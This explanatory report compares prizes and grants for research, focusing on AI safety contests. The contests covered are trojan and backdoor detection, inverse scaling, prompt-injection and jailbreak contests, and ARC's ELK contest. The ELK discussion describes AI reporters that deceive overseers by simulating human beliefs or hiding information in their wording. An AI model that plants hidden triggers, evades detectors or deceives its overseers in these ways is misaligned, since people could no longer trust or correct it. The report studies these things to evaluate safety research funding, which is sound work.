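*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines who wins when anyone can enter. It covers 166 scientific problems that 26 firms posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers rewards for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest in the problems, and Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed those who submitted solutions. People were more likely to win the further their expertise was from the problem's field. Women, whom the study treats as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were also significantly more likely to win than men.

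This doesn't mean that outsiders are generally better at research. The firms posted problems that their own staff had failed to solve despite long efforts. The staff had often tried the field's usual methods already, and the sample excluded problems that specialists could solve quickly. Distance was also self-reported in a survey. The study supports opening a problem to outsiders after specialists are stuck, provided the sponsor can state clearly what would count as a solution.

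A contest in immunology shows how much work it can take to prepare a research problem for competition. Immune cells build their antibody genes by joining pieces from a limited stock and then altering them, and researchers want to know which pieces went into each gene. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest to solve this problem. The organisers rewrote it as a puzzle about strings of letters, with no biology in it, and ran it on TopCoder for two weeks with $6,000 in prize money. Entrants had one set of data to practise on and a hidden set that gave them provisional scores. The organisers kept a third set for the final scoring, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the other two sets.

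The contest drew working programs from 122 people, none of them a computational biologist. Sixteen programs were more accurate than the software that one of the organisers had written for the same task, and 30 were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The best entries were 80% accurate, close to the maximum possible, compared with 77% for the organiser's software. The gain in speed was much larger. On a million sequences, the three fastest programs took 16 seconds, while the organiser's software took 47 minutes and MegaBLAST took more than four hours.

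The entrants also used a wider range of techniques than the in-house software did. Three computer scientists later examined the entrants' programs and identified ten basic techniques in 89 combinations. The in-house software used three of the ten.

But the contest had no grant-funded team to compete against. MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool, and nobody gave the in-house software's developer another two weeks and $6,000 to make it faster. A good programmer hired for that time might have achieved much of the same improvement. The study also covers a single problem, and two of its authors worked for TopCoder. A later paper, *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions*, describes three contests whose solutions beat established algorithms, but these were chosen as examples of success, so they can't be used to estimate how often contests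 fail.

The purse was also only a small part of the full cost. Entrants reported spending 2,684 hours on their programs. At $50 an hour, that labour would be worth about $134,000, or 22 times the purse, before counting the organisers' time. Brunt and colleagues mention that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that competitors for large prizes generally spend between two and ten times the prize money, though they hadn't vetted the figures behind that range. This spending belongs in the full cost of a prize, although sponsors tend to present it as a benefit.

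### What a grant adds

The effect of grants on progress is also hard to measure, because funders try to pick people who would do well anyway. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared NIH applicants whose scores fell just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that one was much more likely to get the money. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%.

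The return looks very low partly because many of the losing applicants found money elsewhere and carried on with their research. The study therefore measures the effect of winning this particular grant, which is smaller than the effect of having funding at all. The result also applies only to applicants near the funding line, not to the strongest proposals, which every sensible funder would support. Counting publications could also miss an improvement in their quality, although Jacob and Lefgren found little effect on citations either.

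The terms of funding may also matter. *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career awards and mostly relied on NIH grants. The institute chooses people instead of projects, supports them for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are usually shorter and tied to a specific project.

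After appointment, the institute's scientists published about 40% more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that ranked lower by citations than any of their earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

This study also has a selection problem. The institute picks scientists it expects to do exceptional work, and matching on past publications can't account for everything its judges noticed. The institute also supports them generously, so the study can't fully separate the effect of patience from the effect of money. Even so, it is useful evidence against the claim that paying for results is the only way to get ambitious research.

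The dominance of grants today is weak evidence that they work better. Prizes were a common way of supporting science in the eighteenth century, and historians have usually said that grants replaced them because grants were superior. *Patterns of Patronage*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, argues instead that the change had more to do with who provided and controlled the money. A grant lets the people in charge use their own judgement about whom to pay, whereas a prize with a stated goal leaves them little choice. Hanson's explanation of why institutions adopted grants is plausible, but grants could still work better even if they spread for political reasons.

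### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigns the same problem to a prize and to a grant, and neither do any of the causal studies that Kudymowa and colleagues list in their main findings. Those causal studies mostly compare winning or offering a prize with not doing so. Williams called for field experiments on prizes, possibly run by government agencies, because the existing evidence was so limited.

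Such an experiment is hard to arrange partly because of its cost. Suppose that grants would solve half of a set of similar problems and prizes would solve 65%. A funder would need about 170 problems for each instrument to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At $500,000 per problem, the expected cost in the earlier example of ten researchers, the experiment would cost $170 million. With small problems like the immunology puzzle, at $6,000 each, the payments would total about $2 million. A funder could reduce that further by scoring the quality of each solution instead of recording only whether there was one. But the experiment would then cover only small, well-defined problems, where most people already expect contests to do well.

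### What carries over to AI safety

These studies measure patents, papers, citations and test scores, none of which shows whether anything became safer. This matters most for the retroactive prizes. Even if a prize caused 40% more papers on a safety topic, the extra papers could address its easiest questions or come from people who had left a more useful topic.

The evidence on contests applies best to safety problems that an organiser can restate for outsiders. Recovering a backdoor trigger is a search for a string, so a programmer who knows nothing about AI safety could make progress on it. Whether a model would behave well in an untested situation is much harder to restate, and outsiders may lose their advantage there. Language models can also now write much of the code that the 122 TopCoder entrants wrote by hand. A safety team that wants a faster program may no longer need so many outside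 programmers, though it could still want their ideas about what to try.

Non-cash rewards probably work in safety too, though by leading to jobs rather than sales. Only about a third of TopCoder's regular contests offered cash, but its ratings were useful to entrants, partly because companies such as Google and Microsoft looked at them when hiring. A safety contest could attract entrants in a similar way if AI companies and research organisations treated a good result as evidence of ability.

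The grant studies need the most adjustment to apply to safety research. Rejected NIH applicants could turn to other funders, while safety researchers may have only a few to approach. A grant could add far more than the 7% that Jacob and Lefgren measured if the applicant would otherwise leave the field, or less if several safety funders would all support the same well-known person. The results for the Howard Hughes institute come from scientists with long records of success, but many applicants for safety fellowships have hardly any record. Giving them five years of patient support is a much less informed bet, which is a reason to start with a shorter fellowship and extend it for those who do well.

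## Safety contests with a checkable answer

Like the immunology contest, several AI safety contests have turned a research problem into a scored task. Their organisers could test most answers, but the test sometimes measured something slightly different from what they wanted to know.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. Inverse scaling is the opposite, where a larger model does worse on a task. It matters for safety because such a fault would grow as models improve, and because it may come from how developers train models. Language models learn to predict text, and the most likely next word isn't always the one the user asked for.

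The Inverse Scaling Prize ran from June to October 2022 and offered up to $250,000 for examples, divided into up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and one grand prize of $100,000. The money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed about two weeks after the final deadline, an example of the risk behind Delaney's advice to choose a fund that won't go bankrupt. Open Philanthropy funded the prizes instead.

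*Inverse Scaling*, by the organisers McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), describes the contest's rules and results. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an argument for why failure would matter. The organisers supplied code for running the questions, and computing credits for entrants who could not otherwise pay. After the first of two rounds, entrants received reviewers' comments and results from more models, which they could use to improve their entries and resubmit.

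The organisers also tested entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't use, so nobody could win just by finding questions that one public model happened to get wrong. Workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, checked a sample of the answers in the winning tasks and agreed with 98–100% of them. This check was essential because a quiz with all its true and false answers swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. Testing could therefore establish whether the effect was real, but a panel had to judge its importance, scoring each entry from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including its novelty and the harm that failure could cause.

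McKenzie and colleagues count 99 entries, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second, while the announcement of the winners gives "over 80 unique submissions". The lower figure presumably counts a task and its revision as one entry, so up to 18 of the 99 may be second attempts. The counts aren't exact, since the announcement of the first-round results gave 43 entries, not 50.

Eleven entries won third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, so the organisers paid out 22% of the purse. McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by the likely cause of the failure.

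| Likely cause | Winning tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instruction | 4 | Told to redefine π as 462, the model still gives its first digit as 3 |
| The model copies a mistake common in human writing | 1 | The model rejects a valid logical argument that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked for two significant figures, the model rounds to two decimal places |
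| Correct examples in the prompt contain a misleading pattern | 2 | The model judges a bet by its result and ignores the odds |

In the task about bets, called Hindsight Neglect, the prompt first gives ten examples in which sensible bets always win and foolish ones always lose. The last question describes someone who takes a 94% chance of losing $50 for a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so it was a bad decision. Small models answer roughly at random. Larger models can detect that the winners in the examples had always decided well, and they do worse because they apply this wrong pattern to the last question and approve the bet.

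Some of the winning tasks had weaknesses that the reviewers missed or accepted. A reader of the results noticed that the correct answer to the logic questions always seemed to be "yes", so a model that had become more inclined to answer "no" would appear to have become worse at logic. Another reader found that a newer GPT-3 model passed an example from the Prompt Injection task once the example's last line began with a lower-case letter, like the lines before it. Failures this sensitive to wording are real, but they are narrower than the task names suggest.

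Nobody won the grand prize, which is fairly informative about the kind of failure that the contest could test. Despite a reward of $100,000 and more than 80 entries, the organisers found no case strongly compelling as a danger in real use. But this is weak evidence about dangerous failures in general, because the rules were restrictive. Entries had to be short pieces of text for a model to complete, usually with a choice of two answers, which ruled out failures that appear only in a long conversation or when a model uses other software. The grand prize also required inverse scaling on every model tested, which would have excluded a serious fault in one company's models.

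### Reversals in larger models

Most of the eleven trends did not hold when the tasks were run on a larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports results on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Training it took about five times as much computing as training any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six others, performance fell with size and then rose again, and on the last one it rose throughout.

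Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do the distractor, such as rounding to decimal places, and so gets the real question wrong more often than it would by guessing. A large model can tell the two tasks apart. They present this as speculation and did not test it.

The way the organisers chose the winners may also explain some of the reversals. They picked tasks on which performance was still falling at the largest model sizes they could test. This made tasks that had already reversed less likely to win, but it didn't exclude those about to reverse. Anyone testing the winners on a larger model should therefore have expected some reversals.

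The problem can remain even after a trend reverses. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year, did well on Hindsight Neglect and three other tasks but poorly on Memo Trap, which asks a model to give a famous saying an unfamiliar ending. On Prompt Injection, models first improved with size and then got worse.

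Prompting also helped. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, none of the four remaining tasks still showed steady decline. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more on most tasks. However, ordinary users rarely write a solved example before asking a question.

The public datasets also let people correct mistakes quickly. The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper used altered prompts, some of which included a solved example, which was a large hint. One of the contest's organisers objected that these were no longer the winning tasks. Wei and colleagues reran the tests with the original prompts and found that two of the four first-round winners recovered, rather than the three they had first reported.

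The most useful finding may therefore be that a trend across smaller models can reverse in either direction, which makes it a poor guide to what a much larger model will do. The contest wasn't designed to find this, but McKenzie and colleagues credit the prize tasks with helping researchers discover it.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues later extended the idea to models that reason at length before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), they looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, adds irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many objects there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little reasoning, but only 85–90% after reasoning at length. When the prompt contained five irrelevant passages, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer.

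The original prize tasks showed little of this effect, so Gema and colleagues had to write new ones, but the contest had still given them a question and a way of testing it to build on. A fellowship paid for this follow-up. Six of the paper's authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and one of the senior authors, Ethan Perez, had helped run the prize.

Inverse scaling still seems to occur on a minority of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard tests on which large models did worse than small ones, with 41.5% correct against 66.1%. The gap is large partly because the paper chose problems on which large models had failed. The share of problems affected is more informative, and it ranged from 3.9% to 11.3% depending on the test.

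*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model that handles images and text did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the typical gap disappeared, and the larger model did better in 101 cases but still clearly worse in 96. The prize tasks are now used mainly as teaching examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses two of them, including Hindsight Neglect, to explain inverse scaling.

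### Trojans in image classifiers

In a contest about trojans, organisers plant the trojans themselves, so they know the answers and can score entries without a panel of judges. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how hard it is to find behaviour that someone has tried to conceal. Its website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), lists $50,000 in prize money from Open Philanthropy and $100 computing grants for student teams that couldn't otherwise take part.

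Entrants received thousands of small networks that classify images, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. A trojaned network gave an answer chosen in advance whenever the image contained a trigger, which was either a small patch or a pattern across the whole image. The organisers made these trojans harder to find than usual by starting from clean networks and keeping the altered versions as similar to the originals as possible.

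Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, compare the winners with the best existing methods, which served as baselines.

| Track | Task | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label | Name the answer that the trigger produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger synthesis | Mark the trigger's place in the image | 6.6% | 28.4% |
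| Evasive trojans | Make trojans that detectors miss (lower is better) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | Detect trojans made by a leading team in the evasive track | 60.3% | 100% |

The detection score is the chance that a detector ranks a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score about 50%. The trigger synthesis score compares the area an entrant marked with the trigger's true area.

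These are large improvements, especially in the final round. Two of the three baseline detectors did no better than guessing on that round's trojans, but within days two teams could perfectly separate the trojaned networks from the clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy to find with a new one. However, the organisers had fixed the final trojans before entrants tuned their detectors to them, and another round might have produced trojans that beat the new detectors.

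The winner of the detection track trained a basic model on simple statistics of each layer's parameters. This suggests that it is hard to plant a trojan without detectably changing a network's weights, and Khilar's 2026 work on language models suggests the same. But entrants had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from, half of them trojaned in the same way as the ones in the test. A defender with one suspect model would not have such a training set.

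The evasive track's scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing some detectors' scores below 50%. A defender can turn a detector that scores 30% into one that scores 70% by reversing its verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning trojans were still harder to detect than the baseline after allowing for this.

Altogether, 193 teams joined and 70 submitted something. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a report on a later European Space Agency trojan contest, calls this turnout very limited, with at most 18 teams in the detection track. Low turnout hardly matters for the detection result, since one team is enough to show that something is possible. It matters more for trigger synthesis, where the best score of 28.4% shows that nobody in a small field had solved the problem after about three months, but not that the problem is especially hard.

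The organisers trained 8,000 networks for the contest, and the detection data remain in a public archive as *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), a 23.7-gigabyte download. Because the organisers did this training themselves, a grant could have paid for the same data without a contest. The prize money paid for the detectors and the winning trojans.

### A thousand triggers in one language model

The 2023 edition moved to language models and a harder task. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with two models, of 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants had the weights, the list of outputs and all the triggers for 20 of those outputs. They had to recover the 800 triggers for the other 80.

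Half of the score was for what the organisers called recall, meaning how closely an entrant's strings resembled the planted triggers. The other half measured whether the strings made the model produce the harmful output.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that the leading teams could reliably draw out the harmful outputs, but nobody identified the planted triggers. No team's recall for the triggers was above 17%, and random text scored about 14–16% through chance overlaps.

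*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one strong run scored 0.167 for recall and 0.987 for producing the outputs, an average of 0.577. A team that produced every output but recovered the planted triggers no better than random text, which has a recall of 0.14, would have averaged 0.570. An entrant could therefore come near the top without learning anything about the planted triggers.

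Planted triggers are hard to identify because many strings produce the same output. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search from the planted triggers in the smaller model, it moved away from about two-thirds of them because slightly different strings worked better. A search for the most effective string will therefore not necessarily end at the planted trigger. Strings that work by accident can mislead someone investigating what an attacker did.

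This negative result is much more informative than most. The hosting site, Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), lists 188 participants in the smaller-model track and 121 in the larger-model track, though some people probably entered both. Anyone with one good graphics processor could work on the smaller model. Entrants couldn't recover the remaining triggers even though they had advantages a real defender would lack, including the exact harmful outputs, some of the triggers and a clean copy of the model.

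However, the leading teams used similar methods, so their failures don't count as many independent attempts. The organisers had also trained the models to resist standard search methods, and they limited computing to two days on one processor. The contest is therefore good evidence that this kind of search doesn't recover planted triggers, but weak evidence that no method could. Straznickas and colleagues think methods based on studying a model's internal workings might do better. They also expect detecting tampering to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the 2023 contest didn't test detection.

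According to *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023), the organisers released the hidden triggers and other test data in December 2023, along with code for comparing new methods with the official results. The task also spread to other fields, with a European Space Agency contest asking entrants to identify triggers in models that forecast measurements over time. According to that contest's report, the 2023 challenge was the only earlier contest with a similar task.

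The other half of the 2023 contest, on red-teaming, was probably the more influential. Entrants had to write programs that made a safety-trained model, Llama 2, carry out 50 listed harmful behaviours. Software did most of the scoring, and people checked the leading teams' results by hand. The list then helped to shape a widely used benchmark, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). *HarmBench* modelled 200 of its 510 harmful behaviours on earlier datasets, including the contest's, and used the full set to compare 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences.

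HarmBench also standardised the length of the answers models write before an attack is judged, a rule any contest would need to compare entries fairly. Earlier papers had used different lengths, and this choice alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standardised way to compare attacks and defences.

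It isn't clear how much the prize money contributed to HarmBench. The contest's lead organiser also led the work on HarmBench, and the organisers had to write their list of behaviours before anyone could enter. They could have used a grant to build the benchmark without running a contest first. The contest did add a trial of the scoring rules by people who had a reason to exploit any weaknesses.

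### False positives in Jane Street's puzzle

Jane Street's 2026 contest gave entrants much less information than the 2023 challenge. The online service showed the models' internal activity as well as their answers, but entrants had no list of outputs to look for. Jane Street promised only that some way of prompting would cause "dramatically different behavior", according to the contest statement an entrant quotes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. An entrant who found something strange could not check whether Jane Street had planted it.

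This led to mistaken claims of success. In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solutions to the warm-up and all three large models. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the second and third models, so at least two of those solutions were wrong or incomplete.

Careful testing didn't prevent the problem. The date that seemed to trigger the first model had kept working in repeated runs, and tushardahiya also checked that similar prompts didn't have the same effect (*What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*).

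Repeated runs can rule out random variation, but a model can have repeatable oddities that nobody planted. Suppose an entrant tries 10,000 prompts, one of which contains the real trigger, and 0.1% of the others reliably produce something odd. The entrant then has about ten false discoveries and one real one. Rerunning those prompts doesn't show which is real, because they all produce odd results again. A published test that accepts or rejects each answer would have let entrants identify the real trigger.

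The warm-up had the opposite problem, because its trigger was too easy to set off. Jane Street meant the model to respond with the golden ratio in English when given the first 15 digits of pi. According to the closing update that tushard relays, merely mentioning pi was often enough. Fewer people would probably have solved the warm-up if only the exact digits had worked, so the number of solvers is weak evidence of how many people can recover an exact string.

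The failures on the second and third models are weaker evidence than the failure in 2023. The large models have nearly 500 times as many parameters as the smaller model in the 2023 contest, and few people have the hardware to run them, so many entrants had to rely on the online service or rent machines. If only about 15 people solved a 7-billion-parameter warm-up with an unusually broad trigger, few people probably made a serious attempt on all three large models. Their failure shows that these backdoors can go unsolved despite weeks of work by a few capable amateurs, but not that a well-equipped team would fail too.

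The first model is more encouraging because three people found a trigger as unlikely as a Game of Life board without knowing what output to look for. This is a positive result, so it holds regardless of how many others tried.

### Contests that collect attacks

Some organisers run contests mainly to collect data on how people attack AI systems. In LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft and its academic partners ran in the winter of 2024–25, entrants sent emails to a simulated AI assistant and tried to make it do something its user hadn't asked for. Software checked whether the assistant had taken the forbidden action, so the organisers didn't need a panel of judges. They offered $10,000 in prizes and published 208,095 different attempts from 839 participants, which is about five cents of prize money per attempt, though many failed.

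Gray Swan runs similar contests on its Arena website. In a 2025 contest with about $170,000 in prizes, entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. Each success cost a little under $3 in prize money, compared with $1.74 in the Gray Swan contest described earlier. The company and its partners used the strongest attacks to build a benchmark for testing other models.

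These contests record every attempt, including the failures, which makes a negative result easier to interpret. If a defence survived 100,000 independent attempts, the chance of success for another attempt of the same kind would be below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. Real attempts aren't independent, because people copy each other and try small variations on one idea. Even so, a company could report how many attempts its defence had survived, which nobody can do for Jane Street's second and third models.

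Attack data also go out of date. Developers can train new models on a published collection, and the models may then resist those attacks without being safer against new ones. The data remain useful for building defences, but measuring how well a current model resists attack requires new attempts. This is a reason to run such contests repeatedly, and it makes each dataset less valuable than its size suggests.

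### Prize money per output

The table divides the prize money by the main output of each contest. It uses the amount paid for the Inverse Scaling Prize and the amount offered for the others.

| Contest | Prize money | Output | Prize money per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 | 11 datasets | $5,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022 | $50,000 | Winning methods in 5 tracks | $10,000 |
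| Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 | $30,000 | Winning methods in 4 tracks | $7,500 |
| Jane Street's puzzle | $50,000 | 1 of 3 large models solved | $50,000 |
| LLMail-Inject | $10,000 | 208,095 attempted attacks | $0.05 |
| Gray Swan's 2025 contest | About $170,000 | More than 60,000 successful attacks | Under $3 |

The 2023 figure assumes that the four tracks shared one prize pool. The hosting site shows $30,000 beside individual tracks, which could mean that they had separate pools, but in 2022 it also showed the full $50,000 pool beside each track.

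The last column isn't a valid ranking of the contests, because one dataset about a new kind of failure may be worth more than thousands of similar attacks. Its figures also depend on what counts as an output. If the useful product of Jane Street's contest is its four backdoored models, which other researchers can study, the contest's figure falls to $12,500 per model. But Jane Street made those models itself and could have released them without offering a prize.

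The prize money also leaves out most of the full cost. For the Inverse Scaling Prize, 17 volunteers reviewed entries, companies ran the tests on their own models, and the organisers spent months on the contest and the paper. If each of 80 entries took 40 hours of work, valued at $50 an hour, entrants contributed another $160,000. Adding this to the prize money brings the cost to about $19,500 per dataset, not counting the organisers' and reviewers' time or the computing.

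For the trojan contests, the missing costs include training thousands of networks and the entrants' time. Jane Street may have spent nearly as much on computing as on prizes. In the contests that collect attacks, someone has to pay for the models to answer every message sent in 1.8 million attempts.

The $55,000 in inverse scaling prizes is less than half of the $127,000 that a four-month Anthropic fellowship costs in 2026. Adding the assumed value of entrants' time brings the total to $215,000, or about 1.7 fellowships. Eleven public datasets still look like good value at that price if they wouldn't have appeared otherwise, but some might have. McKenzie and colleagues list many cases of inverse scaling that researchers had found without a prize, including larger models that repeated common misconceptions more often and memorised more of their training data.

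## Safety contests judged by expert opinion

No program can score an argument about how future AI systems will behave, or a plan for keeping them honest, so a funder who offers a prize for the best one needs experts to choose the winner. Several funders have tried such contests in AI safety since 2017.

### A prize that ran out of entrants

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 through the AI Alignment Prize for work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it. Entrants could choose their own topic but had to first publish the work during the two-month contest. The prize ran for four rounds.

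| Round | Months open | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 2017) | 2 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | About $375 |
| 2 (early 2018) | 2.5 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (spring 2018) | 2.5 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (late 2018) | 5.5 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize totaled $60,000. The wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* on LessWrong, the forum where the contest took place, gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000.

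*Announcement* reports that the prize's first round drew more entries than Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano had hoped for, and that they tripled the planned payment. The top prize went to an essay classifying the ways that pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal can go wrong. Mowshowitz and Slepnev again paid more than planned in the second round.

Entries then fell sharply. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 12 for the third round is the number of participants, who could each submit several entries, while Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) limited everyone to one entry in the fourth. But the fourth round stayed open more than twice as long as any other and still had the fewest entries.

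If entrants respond mainly to expected winnings, the more than fivefold rise in average pay per entry should have drawn people back. One reader made a similar argument for keeping the prize going. But entrants couldn't have known the final payments in advance, and the people who could write a good entry with little effort may have done so in the first round. Another commenter thought newcomers had tried early and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were. The commenter had felt discouraged in the same way in the second round.

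The organisers stopped because participation kept falling. One of them said that the prize was small in money and prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. They thought offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries. More prestige would have helped, but each fall in entries made the prize less prestigious. The same organiser admitted that it wasn't fun to run a project that wasn't growing. LessWrong's page also mentions the time the contest took.

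### Answering proposals with counterexamples

In early 2022, ARC ran a much larger contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. People check on the diamond through a camera, and a thief tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but the people still see it in place. ARC wanted a way to train an extra part of the AI, called the reporter, to tell people what the AI knows.

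Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious training method, which is to use questions that people can already answer. A direct translator reports what the AI knows, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, and if people mislabel any of the training examples, the training will favour the simulator.

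Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a specific situation in which the proposed training would still produce a human simulator. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published, even if ARC could think of a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea.

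The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK prize results* shows how these exchanges went. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator's answers change when someone steals the diamond and fakes the picture to hide the theft, while a simulator's don't. ARC's counterexample was a simulator that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers and describes a random world that fits the picture, so its answers vary without being true. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got only a $1,000 honourable mention.

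Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only if a second AI could use its answers to do some task, since random answers would be useless. ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words. Some entrants dealt with this by stripping out the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC then suggested that the reporter could hide information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so proposals that forced ARC to make it won prizes.

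This way of judging falls between a test and a panel's opinion. Entrants can examine a counterexample and dispute it, but ARC decided which counterexamples were plausible and which were new. ARC acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued that ARC had answered a different proposal from the one submitted. An ARC researcher agreed this was possible. After several exchanges, the researcher offered another counterexample but noted that it wasn't yet a formal description.

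ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won $50,000.

Holden Karnofsky submitted proposals that would have earned $15,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, but was ineligible as a member of ARC's board. Karnofsky estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on the contest, including reading ARC's report. If that was typical of each proposal, entrants spent between 3,940 and 5,910 hours in total, so

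average pay = $274,000 ÷ total hours ≈ $46 to $70 an hour, before judging costs.

The immunology contest described earlier paid about $2 an hour. The ELK estimate is rough because Karnofsky's hours covered more than one proposal and other people worked faster. One person with a background in computer science and AI alignment spent about five hours learning the problem and one hour on a proposal that Christiano later clarified. At six hours per proposal, average pay would be about $230 an hour.

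ELK entrants were unusually well paid on average, though most proposals earned nothing. ARC intended the contest partly to support people learning the problem, and it didn't reserve prizes for ideas new to its staff. In that respect the contest worked rather like a set of small grants paid after the work was done.

The contest was less impressive as a source of ideas. ARC found some new perspectives, tricks and counterexamples, but most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. A few families of ideas covered about 90% of the entries. This overlap is a milder version of the earlier example in which ten researchers all try the same approach, so the last hundred proposals probably added much less than the first hundred.

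The contest didn't solve ELK. In April 2022, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that a simple trick probably wouldn't work, and put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. ARC later published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. That subject lies outside the main types of contest proposals, so the contest doesn't seem to have set ARC's direction. It may have been more useful for finding people who later worked in the field.

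Researchers also disagreed about whether ELK was the right problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a sudden jump in an AI's abilities could change its concepts so much that the reporter could no longer interpret them. Entrants had little reason to pursue that objection, because ARC was paying for answers to its own counterexamples.

### Choosing a panel

In late 2022, the organisers of the AI Alignment Awards invited short essays on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI that lets people turn it off. Open Philanthropy funded the contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry and described newcomers to alignment research as the main target.

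The organisers planned to have students screen the entries if there were many and pass the best to four more experienced judges. The choice of judges drew criticism. One machine learning researcher estimated that the four had one first-author paper at a leading conference between them. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected established researchers to be suspicious of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small community, even if the judging was fair. Another commenter associated two of the judges with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how more modest proposals would fare.

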